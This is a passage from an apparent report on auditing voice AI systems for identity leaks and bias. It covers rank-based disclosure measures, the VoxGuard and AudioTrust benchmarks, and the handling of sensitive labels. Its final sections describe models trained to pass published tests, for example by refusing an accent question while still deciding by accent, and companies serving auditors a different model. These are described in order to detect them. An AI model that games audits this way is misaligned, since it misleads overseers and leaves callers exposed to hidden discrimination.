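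For a company's stored hidden states, the most useful measure may be similarity rank disclosure, because it works on any list of numbers and doesn't need a matching threshold. Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, compared each recording with N reference speakers and noted the rank of the right one. If the right speaker takes a given rank with probability γ, that rank discloses

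log₂(N·γ)

bits of information. With 40 speakers, chance gives γ = 1/40 and no disclosure. If the right speaker comes first half the time, the disclosure at that rank is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, out of the 5.3 needed to identify one person in 40. They tested seven voice disguises. In six, a network trained to notice rhythm, accent and speaking style ranked the right person first more often than a standard voice-recognition network did. A check that used only the standard network would have understated the leak. The test had just 40 speakers, all reading audiobooks.

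*VoxGuard* (2025) tests identity and traits separately, which suits an audit better than testing identity alone. It also reports that speaker-matching models with similar equal error rates can differ by orders of magnitude in how many people they identify when the attacker allows very few false matches.

*AudioTrust* (2025) tests the behaviour of audio models more broadly, covering fairness, privacy, safety, robustness, authentication and made-up answers. It includes closed models, so those tests have to rely on the models' answers rather than their hidden states. An auditor could borrow from all of these, but none examines what a company stores.

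### Sensitive labels and training for the test

Auditors checking for bias need to know which groups people belong to. A list of people's accents, ages and illnesses is sensitive even with the names removed, because a few traits together can identify a person.

An auditor running a voice-swap test doesn't need to label customers. She can pay volunteers, record only the traits under test, keep the labels away from the bank and delete them once she has published the totals. The EU's AI Act also allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. Privacy is harder to protect when the trait is a health condition. Actors can't reliably imitate Parkinson's disease, so the auditor needs patients, and a small group of patients is easy to identify. Volunteers may also differ from the bank's real callers, and comparing past decisions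 by group would require labels for those callers. The auditor could ask callers to state their own background voluntarily. This is safer than having software guess it from their voices, but it may leave out the people most worried about discrimination.

Another objection is that companies can train their models to pass any published test. A model could learn to refuse to answer "What accent does this caller have?" while its decisions still depend on the accent. Even so, He and colleagues want companies to release their tests, because outsiders can't repeat the ones that closed developers run. They also point out that several public benchmarks reward models for identifying sex, age and emotion, so a test can itself encourage the wrong behaviour.

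The auditor can publish her method, code and some examples, and write new scripts with new voices for each audit. If the assistant treats callers equally on the published scripts but not on the new ones, she has evidence that the developer trained it for the test. If it treats them equally on both, any training on the published scripts has produced the behaviour the audit was meant to encourage. She should also place the calls through ordinary phone lines at irregular times, because a company that recognises an auditor's account could give it a different model.
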